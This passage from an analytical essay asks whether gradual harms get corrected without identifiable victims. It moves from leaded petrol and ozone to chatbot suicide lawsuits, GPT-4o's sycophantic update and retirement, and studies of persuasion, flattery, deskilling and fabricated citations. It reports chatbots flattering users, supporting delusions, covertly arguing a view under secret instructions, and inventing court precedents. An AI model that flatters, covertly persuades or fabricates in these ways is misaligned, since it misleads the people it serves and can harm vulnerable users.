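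In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson explained that everyone was now exposed to lead. Kehoe had therefore never had an unexposed group to compare with the workers. Patterson had noticed how easily lead contaminated samples while measuring the age of the Earth, and went on to study Greenland ice, ancient mummies and fish from the deep Pacific. Patterson estimated that people now carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. After Patterson refused to work with Ethyl, the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing research contract, and the American Petroleum Institute ended another.

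### Five IQ points

Needleman's best-known study, published in 1979, examined children who had no obvious symptoms. Needleman and colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, because teeth retain lead that a blood test can miss. They compared the lead levels with the children's intelligence and behaviour. Children with more lead had IQs about five points lower on average.

The industry dismissed this loss as small. But suppose that IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that lead lowers every child's score by five points:

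- The share of children scoring below 70 rises from 2.3% to 4.8%.
- The share scoring above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1.0%.

If every child's score fell by five points, about 25,000 more children in a million would score below 70 and 13,000 fewer would score above 130. A parent whose child scores 98 could not know that the score would otherwise have been 103, so the loss can be detected only by comparing large groups.

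The American phase-down began before the study, partly for a technical reason. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters to its new cars to meet the Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so those cars would need unleaded petrol. General Motors was free to oppose leaded petrol because it had sold Ethyl in 1962.

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol on health grounds. Its medical officers worried that somebody might invent a converter without platinum, which would let lead return. The manufacturers sued, arguing among other things that lead in the air had never poisoned anybody, and so in effect demanding an identifiable victim. They won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court ruled that the Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to act before harm occurred. The court also let the agency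 consider petrol together with other sources of lead, so it did not have to prove petrol alone was dangerous.

Blood surveys then showed that the policy was working. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by 50%, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. By the early 1990s the share of young children with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood had dropped from 77.8% to 4.4%. (Manufacturers were also removing lead from paint and food cans, so petrol does not account for the whole improvement.)

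The first warnings about leaded petrol date from 1922. The EPA ordered a phase-out in 1973, which the United States finished in 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in 2021, 99 years after those warnings.

Germany restricted lead in petrol from 1972 on scientific advice, without much public pressure. Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, moved more slowly. It adopted a policy of lead-free petrol in 1983, after a campaign funded by a millionaire and shortly before an election. Germany then supported the change across Europe because it wanted catalytic converters to protect its forests. A contributor to Needleman and Gee's history calls it pure chance that concerns about lead and forests arose at the same time.

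### What stood in for victims

Five factors did much to get these harms corrected, as identifiable victims might have done. Most of these factors are also at least partly present in the case of climate change, which governments have so far only slowed.

| Substitute for victims | Ozone depletion | Leaded petrol | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed quantity to measure | Dobson units of ozone | Micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood | Tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted |
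| A known mechanism | Chlorine destroys ozone | Lead damages the brain | Carbon dioxide traps heat |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No |
| An affordable replacement | Yes, once companies developed it | Yes | For some uses |
| A regulator able to act without a complainant | Yes, in countries that adopted controls | Yes | Yes in many countries, but with weaker international rules |

An agreed quantity is most useful when it has a long record and scientists understand what changes it. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and reports that the hole would have been at least a million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals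 were still at their peak. Someone who saw only the two years' figures might conclude that the treaty was failing.

Climate change shows that good measurement is not enough to correct a diffuse harm. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% this year, but that total emissions, including those from deforestation, will rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. There has been some correction, since total emissions have grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before. But national plans would deliver at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035, according to the UN report described in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

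The main difference is probably the cost of stopping. Magraw (2008) notes that a much broader set of activities causes climate change, so dealing with it takes many more measures. Cost-benefit analysis also worked against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because, according to Sunstein, influential studies projected that it would cost the United States far more than the country would gain. Counting statistical victims does not help them much if officials count mainly their own citizens or if the remedy looks too expensive.

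Money could solve part of the ozone problem. An Indian diplomat told Benedick it was a "rich man's problem" that needed a "rich man's solution". The treaty set up a fund to help poorer countries. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot pay wealthy emitters to stop.

A replacement is not enough by itself either. Engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol could prevent engine knocking, but it was less profitable than lead. Lead lost its dominance only after carmakers needed unleaded petrol and a regulator was willing to act.

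Three cases cannot show which of the five substitutes are essential, and two of the three are famous successes. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, notes that people commonly regard the Montreal Protocol as the only successful treaty on a global environmental risk. The two successes are still enough to reject the fourth premise as a general rule, because they show that something other than identifiable victims can get a profitable and widely used product withdrawn, although the withdrawal of lead took half a century to begin.

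### Measuring public knowledge

AI systems that damage public knowledge or institutions would have some of these substitutes. Fairly few companies develop the most capable models, and the European Commission can already investigate large platforms without waiting for a complaint. A replacement might be a version of the same chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, although a company would find this less attractive if customers preferred the original.

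There is no agreed measure of public knowledge that could substitute for identifiable victims. Everybody who measures lead in blood is measuring the same thing, but people disagree about what a well-informed public would know. If voters became better at recalling medical facts but worse at judging whether a source was reliable, one survey would show an improvement and another a decline, and a company could cite whichever suited it.

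The mechanism is also less certain than chlorine chemistry. Researchers can test in an experiment whether a chatbot misleads its users, but it is much harder to predict what happens when those users talk to others, vote and write things that later chatbots learn from. People might also change their behaviour after hearing about a study.

Patterson's discovery about comparison groups also applies to AI. Once most people use AI systems, those who don't will be unusual in other ways, and they will still read articles and talk to colleagues influenced by AI. Researchers could then repeat Kehoe's mistake of treating what is typical as harmless. Patterson could use old ice to find the natural level of lead. Surveys from before chatbots became common could provide a similar baseline, but only for the questions they included.

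Measurement can also fail for ordinary reasons. In 1982 the British government set the blood lead level requiring action at 25 micrograms per decilitre because nearly everybody was already below it, not because that level was known to be safe. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that even the ozone layer is losing some of its monitors.

Lead pollution did not impair the instruments used to measure it. The industry could pay for research and put pressure on Patterson's employer, but it could not change the lead in the Greenland ice. A decline in public knowledge could affect its own measurement, because the people who measure it are part of the public. A survey office might use AI to write its questions and sort the answers, while respondents use a chatbot to fill in the form. The results could then look good while knowledge declines,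 much as in Christiano's scenario. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing people in person and scoring some answers by hand.

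## AI products whose harms had named victims, and those whose harms did not

Comparing two harms from the same kind of product is more informative than comparing a chatbot with a gas that thins the ozone layer, because the companies, the technology and the regulators stay roughly the same. Critics blame chatbots and social media both for the deaths of particular teenagers and for making the public worse informed, and these two complaints have had very different results.

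### Parents who sued chatbot companies

Character.ai lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or design their own. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then alleged that its chatbots had given their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. The company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). No court therefore decided whether the allegations in those five cases were true.

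Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. OpenAI denies responsibility.

In February 2026 a Californian court grouped the Raines' case with similar cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve in all, and some of the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, traces the cases in its *Case Update* to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further lawsuits, also unproven, including one over the death of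 a 15-year-old.

Both companies changed their products. Character.ai added messages directing users to mental health resources, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, leaving them only one-off stories and videos. This was a partial reversal, because the company kept these conversations, its main feature, for adults.

*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that, on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month later, and by January 2026 it was using software in most countries to estimate which users were under 18. Safeguards usually take time to design, so OpenAI had probably begun some of this work before the lawsuit, but the date of the post is unlikely to be a coincidence.

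Legislators also responded to the parents. Garcia campaigned for a California law, signed in October 2025, that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. Operators must also regularly remind users they know are children that the chatbot is a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. On the same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that some of the parents wanted, fearing that it might stop children from using chatbots altogether.

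Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to the company, bereaved families were at most part of the reason. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company also listed operational problems alongside legal and regulatory ones. It was also competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

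The platform may well survive. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a named buyer has bid more than $32 million and plans to keep the service running if the bankruptcy court approves the sale. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The families' lawsuits may therefore have a more lasting effect on who can use the chatbots than on whether they stay available.

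### Complaints that came along with the deaths

People have complained about chatbots' effects on reasoning and knowledge for as long as parents have complained about their effects on children. Both complaints appeared in the lawsuits that eight American state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also object to harm to critical thinking, poor tax advice and the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable".

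Most of the examples in the complaints nevertheless concern physical harm, or things that could lead to it, such as encouraging suicide, violence or paranoia. A state can enforce its consumer protection law without showing that anyone in particular was hurt, so the attorneys general do not need a victim for the other examples, but they still chose to put the victims first.

This suggests a way for a diffuse harm to come before a court. Once a death has led to a lawsuit against a company, lawyers can add complaints that would never have justified a suit by themselves, and a judge may order changes that address both kinds of harm. But the added complaints are the easiest to give up in a settlement. If OpenAI offered the states strong protections for children and nothing on critical thinking, few voters would object.

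### Children and voters on social media

Social media has been in use longer, and its record includes a few official findings as well as allegations. In Britain, 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about depression and self-harm online. A coroner concluded in 2022 that this material had contributed to her death. Her father, Ian Russell, became a leading campaigner for the Online Safety Act of 2023. While the bill was in parliament, the government removed platforms' duties to deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults, but kept similar duties for children.

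Australia provides an even closer comparison, because in 2024 its government had two social media bills before parliament. One would have let the communications regulator enforce standards on how platforms handle misinformation. The other required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. On 24 November the government abandoned the misinformation bill because it could not win enough votes in the Senate. Four days later the Senate passed the age limit, which took effect in December 2025.

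Parents whose children had died after bullying or sexual extortion online had lobbied for the age limit, and a newspaper campaign told their stories. Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, about the effects of phones and social media on children, also contributed. The premier of South Australia, who proposed a state law first, has said that he began working on it after his wife read the book. Haidt's argument rests mainly on statistics about a whole generation.

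In the United States, much of the pressure came through the courts. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their products as a child. In June, YouTube settled with a boy who claimed it had damaged his mental health (Claims Journal, *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children*, 2026). The terms were confidential, and the trial was a month away (Patton, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*, 2026). In August, Meta settled with state attorneys general and agreed to sweeping changes to protect children on its platforms (Wilkins, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, 2026).

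After the 2016 presidential election, Meta began paying independent organisations to check claims on Facebook. When they rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. The election and the reports of Russian interference drew enough news coverage to get the programme started without anyone identifying a misled voter. But in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end the programme in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with a system in which users write and rate corrections.

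Four months earlier, Meta had introduced accounts with tighter limits for teenagers, so it was adding protections against one harm while removing them for another. Fact-checking organisations lost contracts and protested, but for the reasons Olson gave, the readers who lost the labels had little to gain by fighting for them. This suggests that identifiable victims may help to keep a safeguard in place as well as to get it introduced.

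### Other explanations for the difference

Companies and governments may have done less about misinformation because the evidence of harm was weaker. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta changed what thousands of consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Political attitudes changed little when a chronological feed replaced the algorithmic one for three months, or when users saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. The experiments could not detect effects that took many years or reached everybody at once, but they gave politicians a respectable reason to doubt that algorithms were dividing the country.

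The evidence about teenagers is disputed too. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media changes the health of adolescents as a population. Legislators acted anyway, so scientific doubt cannot be the whole explanation.

Uncertainty about social media's average effects does less to weaken an individual case, because a jury can examine one child's messages and medical records without deciding what social media does to children in general. Chatbot conversations are especially good evidence because they are in writing, so a parent can read exactly what the chatbot told their child. A transcript is less useful to someone who does not know that a chatbot has misled them.

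Free-speech law is a better explanation, at least in the United States. The First Amendment protects most false statements, and courts would probably strike down a law against political misinformation. Lawyers for the parents have tried to avoid this problem by suing over a product's design rather than its output. In 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's case declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage, and the case settled before the question was resolved.

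But the First Amendment did not require Meta to end a voluntary programme, and Australia has no equivalent of it, although opponents of the Australian misinformation bill did argue that the bill threatened free speech. American law also makes exceptions to free-speech protection that depend on identifiable victims. In 2023 Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a claim by Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, over false statements that the company had helped to rig the 2020 election. Dominion, unlike viewers who merely believed the statements, could sue because they were about the company. Free-speech law is therefore only partly an alternative to the explanation based on victims, since some of its own rules depend on whether a victim can be identified.

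Party conflict probably mattered at least as much. A politician who calls a claim misinformation is often saying that the other side's voters believe something false. Zuckerberg made his announcement less than two weeks before the inauguration of Donald Trump, whose supporters had long accused fact-checkers of favouring Democrats. Both of Australia's main parties backed the age limit, but the opposition and the Greens refused to support the misinformation bill.

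The hardest alternative to rule out is that people simply agree on protecting children. Nearly all of the successful cases so far involve victims who were both identifiable and young. To separate the two, one would want to look at identifiable adults, and at children whom nobody can identify as victims:

| | People had identified victims | Nobody had identified victims |
|---|---|---|
| **Children** | Character.ai ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Many schools restricted phones because they distract pupils |
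| **Adults** | OpenAI moved some sensitive conversations to other models | Meta introduced fact-checking and later ended it in the United States |

Each box contains only one example, and phones are not an AI product, but the table suggests that the victims' youth has an effect separate from whether they are identified. Schools did not need to identify a particular child whose marks had fallen before they restricted phones. Adults also sued OpenAI, but its parental controls and age estimates do not protect them, and in January 2026 the company was still working on a version of ChatGPT for over-18s that would "treat adults like adults". Having identified victims seems to have helped adults somewhat, since OpenAI changed how it handled their most sensitive conversations, but it helped children more.

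### The flattering update

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o avoids some of these problems because it involves one company and one model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring sample responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new score, combined with other changes, weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

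OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released it. This is a small example of the problem in Christiano's scenario, in which a measurable proxy improves while the real goal suffers.

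The public noticed the problem within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions and destructive plans. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote at the time that several journalists had contacted him because they wanted to write about it. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough evidence of the problem to change the model's standing instructions, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

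OpenAI's account of the decision does not mention anyone who had been hurt. The update may have harmed some people, especially those whose delusions it encouraged, but none of them had to come forward before OpenAI withdrew it. The harm was mostly diffuse, since a typical user got a little more praise than they deserved. The update is therefore another counterexample to the claim that companies withdraw only systems with identifiable victims. It is a better one than TikTok Lite in one respect, because the trial suggested that customers liked the update.

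The correction was easy because OpenAI still had the previous version, which took only about a day to restore, and because users could demonstrate the fault to one another. Anyone could describe a terrible business plan to ChatGPT, receive extravagant praise and post a screenshot, and other people could repeat the test. Users also remembered how the model had behaved the week before. If OpenAI had made GPT-4o slightly more flattering every month for three years, each version would have seemed normal compared with the last.

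After public ridicule, OpenAI reversed the sudden increase in flattery but left the ordinary level in place. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before this update. Adam Raine died two weeks before the release, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. If the Raines are right about ChatGPT, the danger already existed in the version that OpenAI restored, or in one very like it.

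### The users who got their model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI described GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it led to less unhealthy emotional reliance. Replacing old models is routine, so the removal was not mainly a safety measure, but the people most attached to GPT-4o would have lost access to a model with a known tendency to flatter.

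Those people objected immediately. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, found that 402 (27%) expressed some kind of attachment, such as companionship. Other posts came from people who relied on the model for work or resented losing the choice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a close friend and wrote, "I cried all morning."

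OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The campaigners had most of the advantages that had helped the A-level students. They had all lost the same thing on the same day, they knew who had taken it, and the remedy already existed. They could also cancel their subscriptions. This time, though, people with a shared complaint got a withdrawal reversed, less than three weeks before the Raines sued over the same model.

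Some of the campaigners, who described the newer models as cold and robotic, may have blamed the wrong thing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models and rejected the idea that a loss of empathy explains the difference. Customers' unhappiness was enough for OpenAI to restore the model without settling that question.

One critic cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* saw the campaign as a symptom of the problem, arguing that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it even though it was unsafe. This may be true of some users, but it is unfair to those who had built their work around the model. It also makes the charge of dependence impossible to answer, because it treats any objection to losing the product as further evidence, even though people also protest when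 they lose a good product.

The episode nevertheless complicates the idea that identifiable victims help people keep control of automation. Withdrawing a system can also harm identifiable people, and they will often be easier to find than the people the system was harming. A user who has lost a companion knows it at once, but someone whose judgement has got slightly worse after two years of agreeable conversation may not notice, and may well join the campaign to keep the model.

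### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI looked for a compromise in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. The head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Users could still choose GPT-4o, but it would not always handle the conversations that mattered most to them or to the lawsuit.

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI again removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, having announced the decision on 29 January. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now had the warmth and options users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because people on the free version could not. Business customers kept it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other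 ChatGPT models*.

The campaign continued. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with its hashtag between August 2025 and the end of March 2026. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report written eight months after the removal, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that other people could run it. The supporter complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o obsolete but too valuable to ever release. Developers can still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI plans to shut those versions down on 14 January 2027.

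It is hard to say why the second removal lasted when the first did not. The second time, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice instead of none, the replacements had improved, and fewer people were still using the model. OpenAI also faced more lawsuits, which the court grouped together in the same month that GPT-4o left ChatGPT. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its announcement, but a company facing a dozen lawsuits over a product has obvious reasons to withdraw it and to avoid saying the lawsuits were why.

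The families may therefore have helped to end GPT-4o, but the evidence is circumstantial. There is better evidence that identified victims influence which part of a product a company changes. After the lawsuits, Character.ai and OpenAI concentrated on children and on conversations about suicide. Nobody had sued over a death blamed on a chatbot's errors about politics or history, and neither company responded to the parents by making its chatbots more reliable on those subjects.

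We cannot tell from these few cases how large the effect is, because the victims differed from everyone else in age and in how badly they were hurt. The cases also leave out corrections that drew little attention. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in five major updates during its first year, and the public remembers only one. The other four may have fixed faults that had no victims, or introduced faults that nobody noticed.

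## Which gradual harms to knowledge and institutions would lack victims

The third premise of the argument is that gradual AI harm to public knowledge or institutions would, like those unnoticed faults, be spread thinly, hard to trace and suffered by nobody in particular. This is truer of some harms than others. The table covers the four harms that critics of AI raise most often. It splits professional text in two because the premise clearly fails for one part of it.

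| Harm | Who is harmed | Do they know? | Can anyone trace it to a system? | What event would report it? | Seen so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that shift or flatter beliefs | Users and the people they deal with | Rarely, except in severe cases | Yes for groups, seldom for one person | A blatant malfunction, a death or a disputed election | Yes, but small in ordinary use |
| Loss of skill through delegation to AI | Users and those who rely on them, such as patients | Not always | Only by comparing groups | A failed exam or a long outage | Yes in the short term, disputed in the long term |
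| Fabricated citations | Clients, opponents and readers | Yes, once somebody looks up the source | Usually, through the person who signed the document | A court order or a retraction | Yes |
| Plausible but poor professional text | Anyone who relies on it | Rarely | Seldom, once others have copied it | Perhaps none | Partly |
| Institutions that depend less on citizens | Nearly everyone | They notice lost jobs more than lost influence | Not to any single system | A strike that no longer works | Mostly predicted |

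### Chatbots that shift beliefs

Chatbots can be very persuasive in political conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation moved opinions on British political issues 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same AI. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. But researchers had paid the participants, and few users choose to debate issues like electoral reform with a chatbot in their free time.

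Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

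The single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a yes-or-no vote, these would be shifts of about 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point.

The hidden persuader rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Users whose habits gave it more openings saw its arguments more than twice as often as those who gave it the fewest, but their views changed no more.

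This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly shift public opinion in a country by editing its chatbot's instructions. However, the experiment covered one issue for eight weeks, and its participants knew they were in a study. It also did not test a model trained specifically to persuade.

Even so, the experiment suggests that the victims of such a campaign would be hard to identify. Users of the persuasive chatbot rated it only 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale of whether it was trying to persuade them. If the 1-point shift were real and applied to ten million voters, it would change about 100,000 votes, and hardly any of those voters would know that the chatbot had changed theirs. A candidate who lost by 50,000 votes would have an obvious grievance but would struggle to prove that the chatbot was responsible.

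But auditors could catch the company without finding a misled voter. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and see whether its answers became more political.

### Chatbots that flatter

Chatbots don't need secret instructions to flatter users, because users like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those with a flattering chatbot ended up about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to make amends.

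The other chatbot in this experiment criticized what users had done, which may explain part of the difference. But users trusted the flattering version more, and participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". People harmed in this way are likely to be satisfied with the conversation. The person they quarrelled with may not get an apology, but has no reason to suspect that a chatbot played a part.

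There is less evidence that the damage builds up. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. The researchers found no effect on intellectual humility or on how much time people spent with others.

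Flattery does have identifiable victims in severe cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The researchers usually could not see what happened next, but some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

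*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of such harm. In 59 of the reports, the chatbot had supported the user's beliefs, and in three it had challenged them. Ninety of the reports were second-hand, which makes sense because people with delusions may be the last to recognise them. A sister or a flatmate can therefore see that someone is a victim months before the victim sees any problem.

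### Losing skills

Letting AI do a task can leave people worse at it, at least for a few minutes. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5. After the researchers took the AI away without warning, people who had used it solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for the others.

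This comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded people who got too many early problems wrong, and people who couldn't do fractions could avoid exclusion by using the AI. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everybody beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for a correct answer, so some people may simply have lost patience when the AI was taken away.

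Other trials have found larger effects. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who learned a task with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. The experiment had only 52 participants. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this and similar trials and cautions that they alone do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

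Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the effect in ordinary study. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths programme, with 3.2 million learning interactions. They compared word problems, which students can easily give to a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to hand over. They concluded that AI had reduced how long students spent and how much they learned. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and could see a pattern across millions of exercises that no student could have noticed in their own homework.

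But AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains faded for students who had the AI write for them, but this comparison includes few people because they made up only 9% of AI users.

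People's awareness of these effects varies too. In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people using AI did better on reasoning questions but overestimated their scores by about four points. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, however, students who had been allowed to use AI guessed its effect on their scores fairly accurately.

Some evidence on whether AI erodes skills that people already have comes from doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors whose hospitals introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to the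 study, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

Suppose that AI did cause the decline. Out of every 100 patients, about 78 would now be told that the doctor found no adenoma, and in six of those 78 the same doctor would have found one before. Each of the 78 therefore has roughly an 8% chance of being a victim. They have no way to find out whether they are one, and a patient who develops cancer years later is unlikely to blame software that was switched off during the examination.

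A Norwegian trial found no statistically significant loss of skill among experienced doctors after a period of using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% afterwards, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a fall to about 23%. Norway keeps a national register of colonoscopies, so it could detect a decline without waiting for a patient to complain.

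The kind of skill people lose also matters. Sharma and colleagues note that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has not obviously lost any power over their life. Losing the ability to tell when an AI system is wrong would be more serious.

### Text that nobody checked

Fabricated court citations have identifiable victims, culprits and dates. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed precedents that ChatGPT had invented. In 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the real judges ChatGPT had falsely credited with the opinions. Haber's *The Invisible Ripple Effect* cites a database that had recorded 979 court cases involving AI fabrications by 1 March 2026.

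Courts are good at catching fabricated citations because the opposing lawyer has a reason to look for them and anyone can check whether a case exists. The document also carries a lawyer's name. The third premise is therefore wrong about fabricated citations. However, these penalties are not reversals, because judges punished the lawyers and ChatGPT stayed in use.

Similar mistakes have embarrassed governments and their advisers. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on automated penalties for welfare recipients, after an academic noticed invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Haber describes a White House health report from the same year that cited nonexistent sources. Officials first blamed "formatting issues" and then published a corrected version.

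Haber is more worried about errors that persist. A lawyer might copy a flawed paragraph from a firm's files, a judge might repeat it, and later lawyers could then cite the judge. By then, it would be hard to tell which system made the mistake, or whether AI was involved at all. Omissions are even harder to detect, because a search can show that a case does not exist but cannot easily show that a brief left out its best argument.

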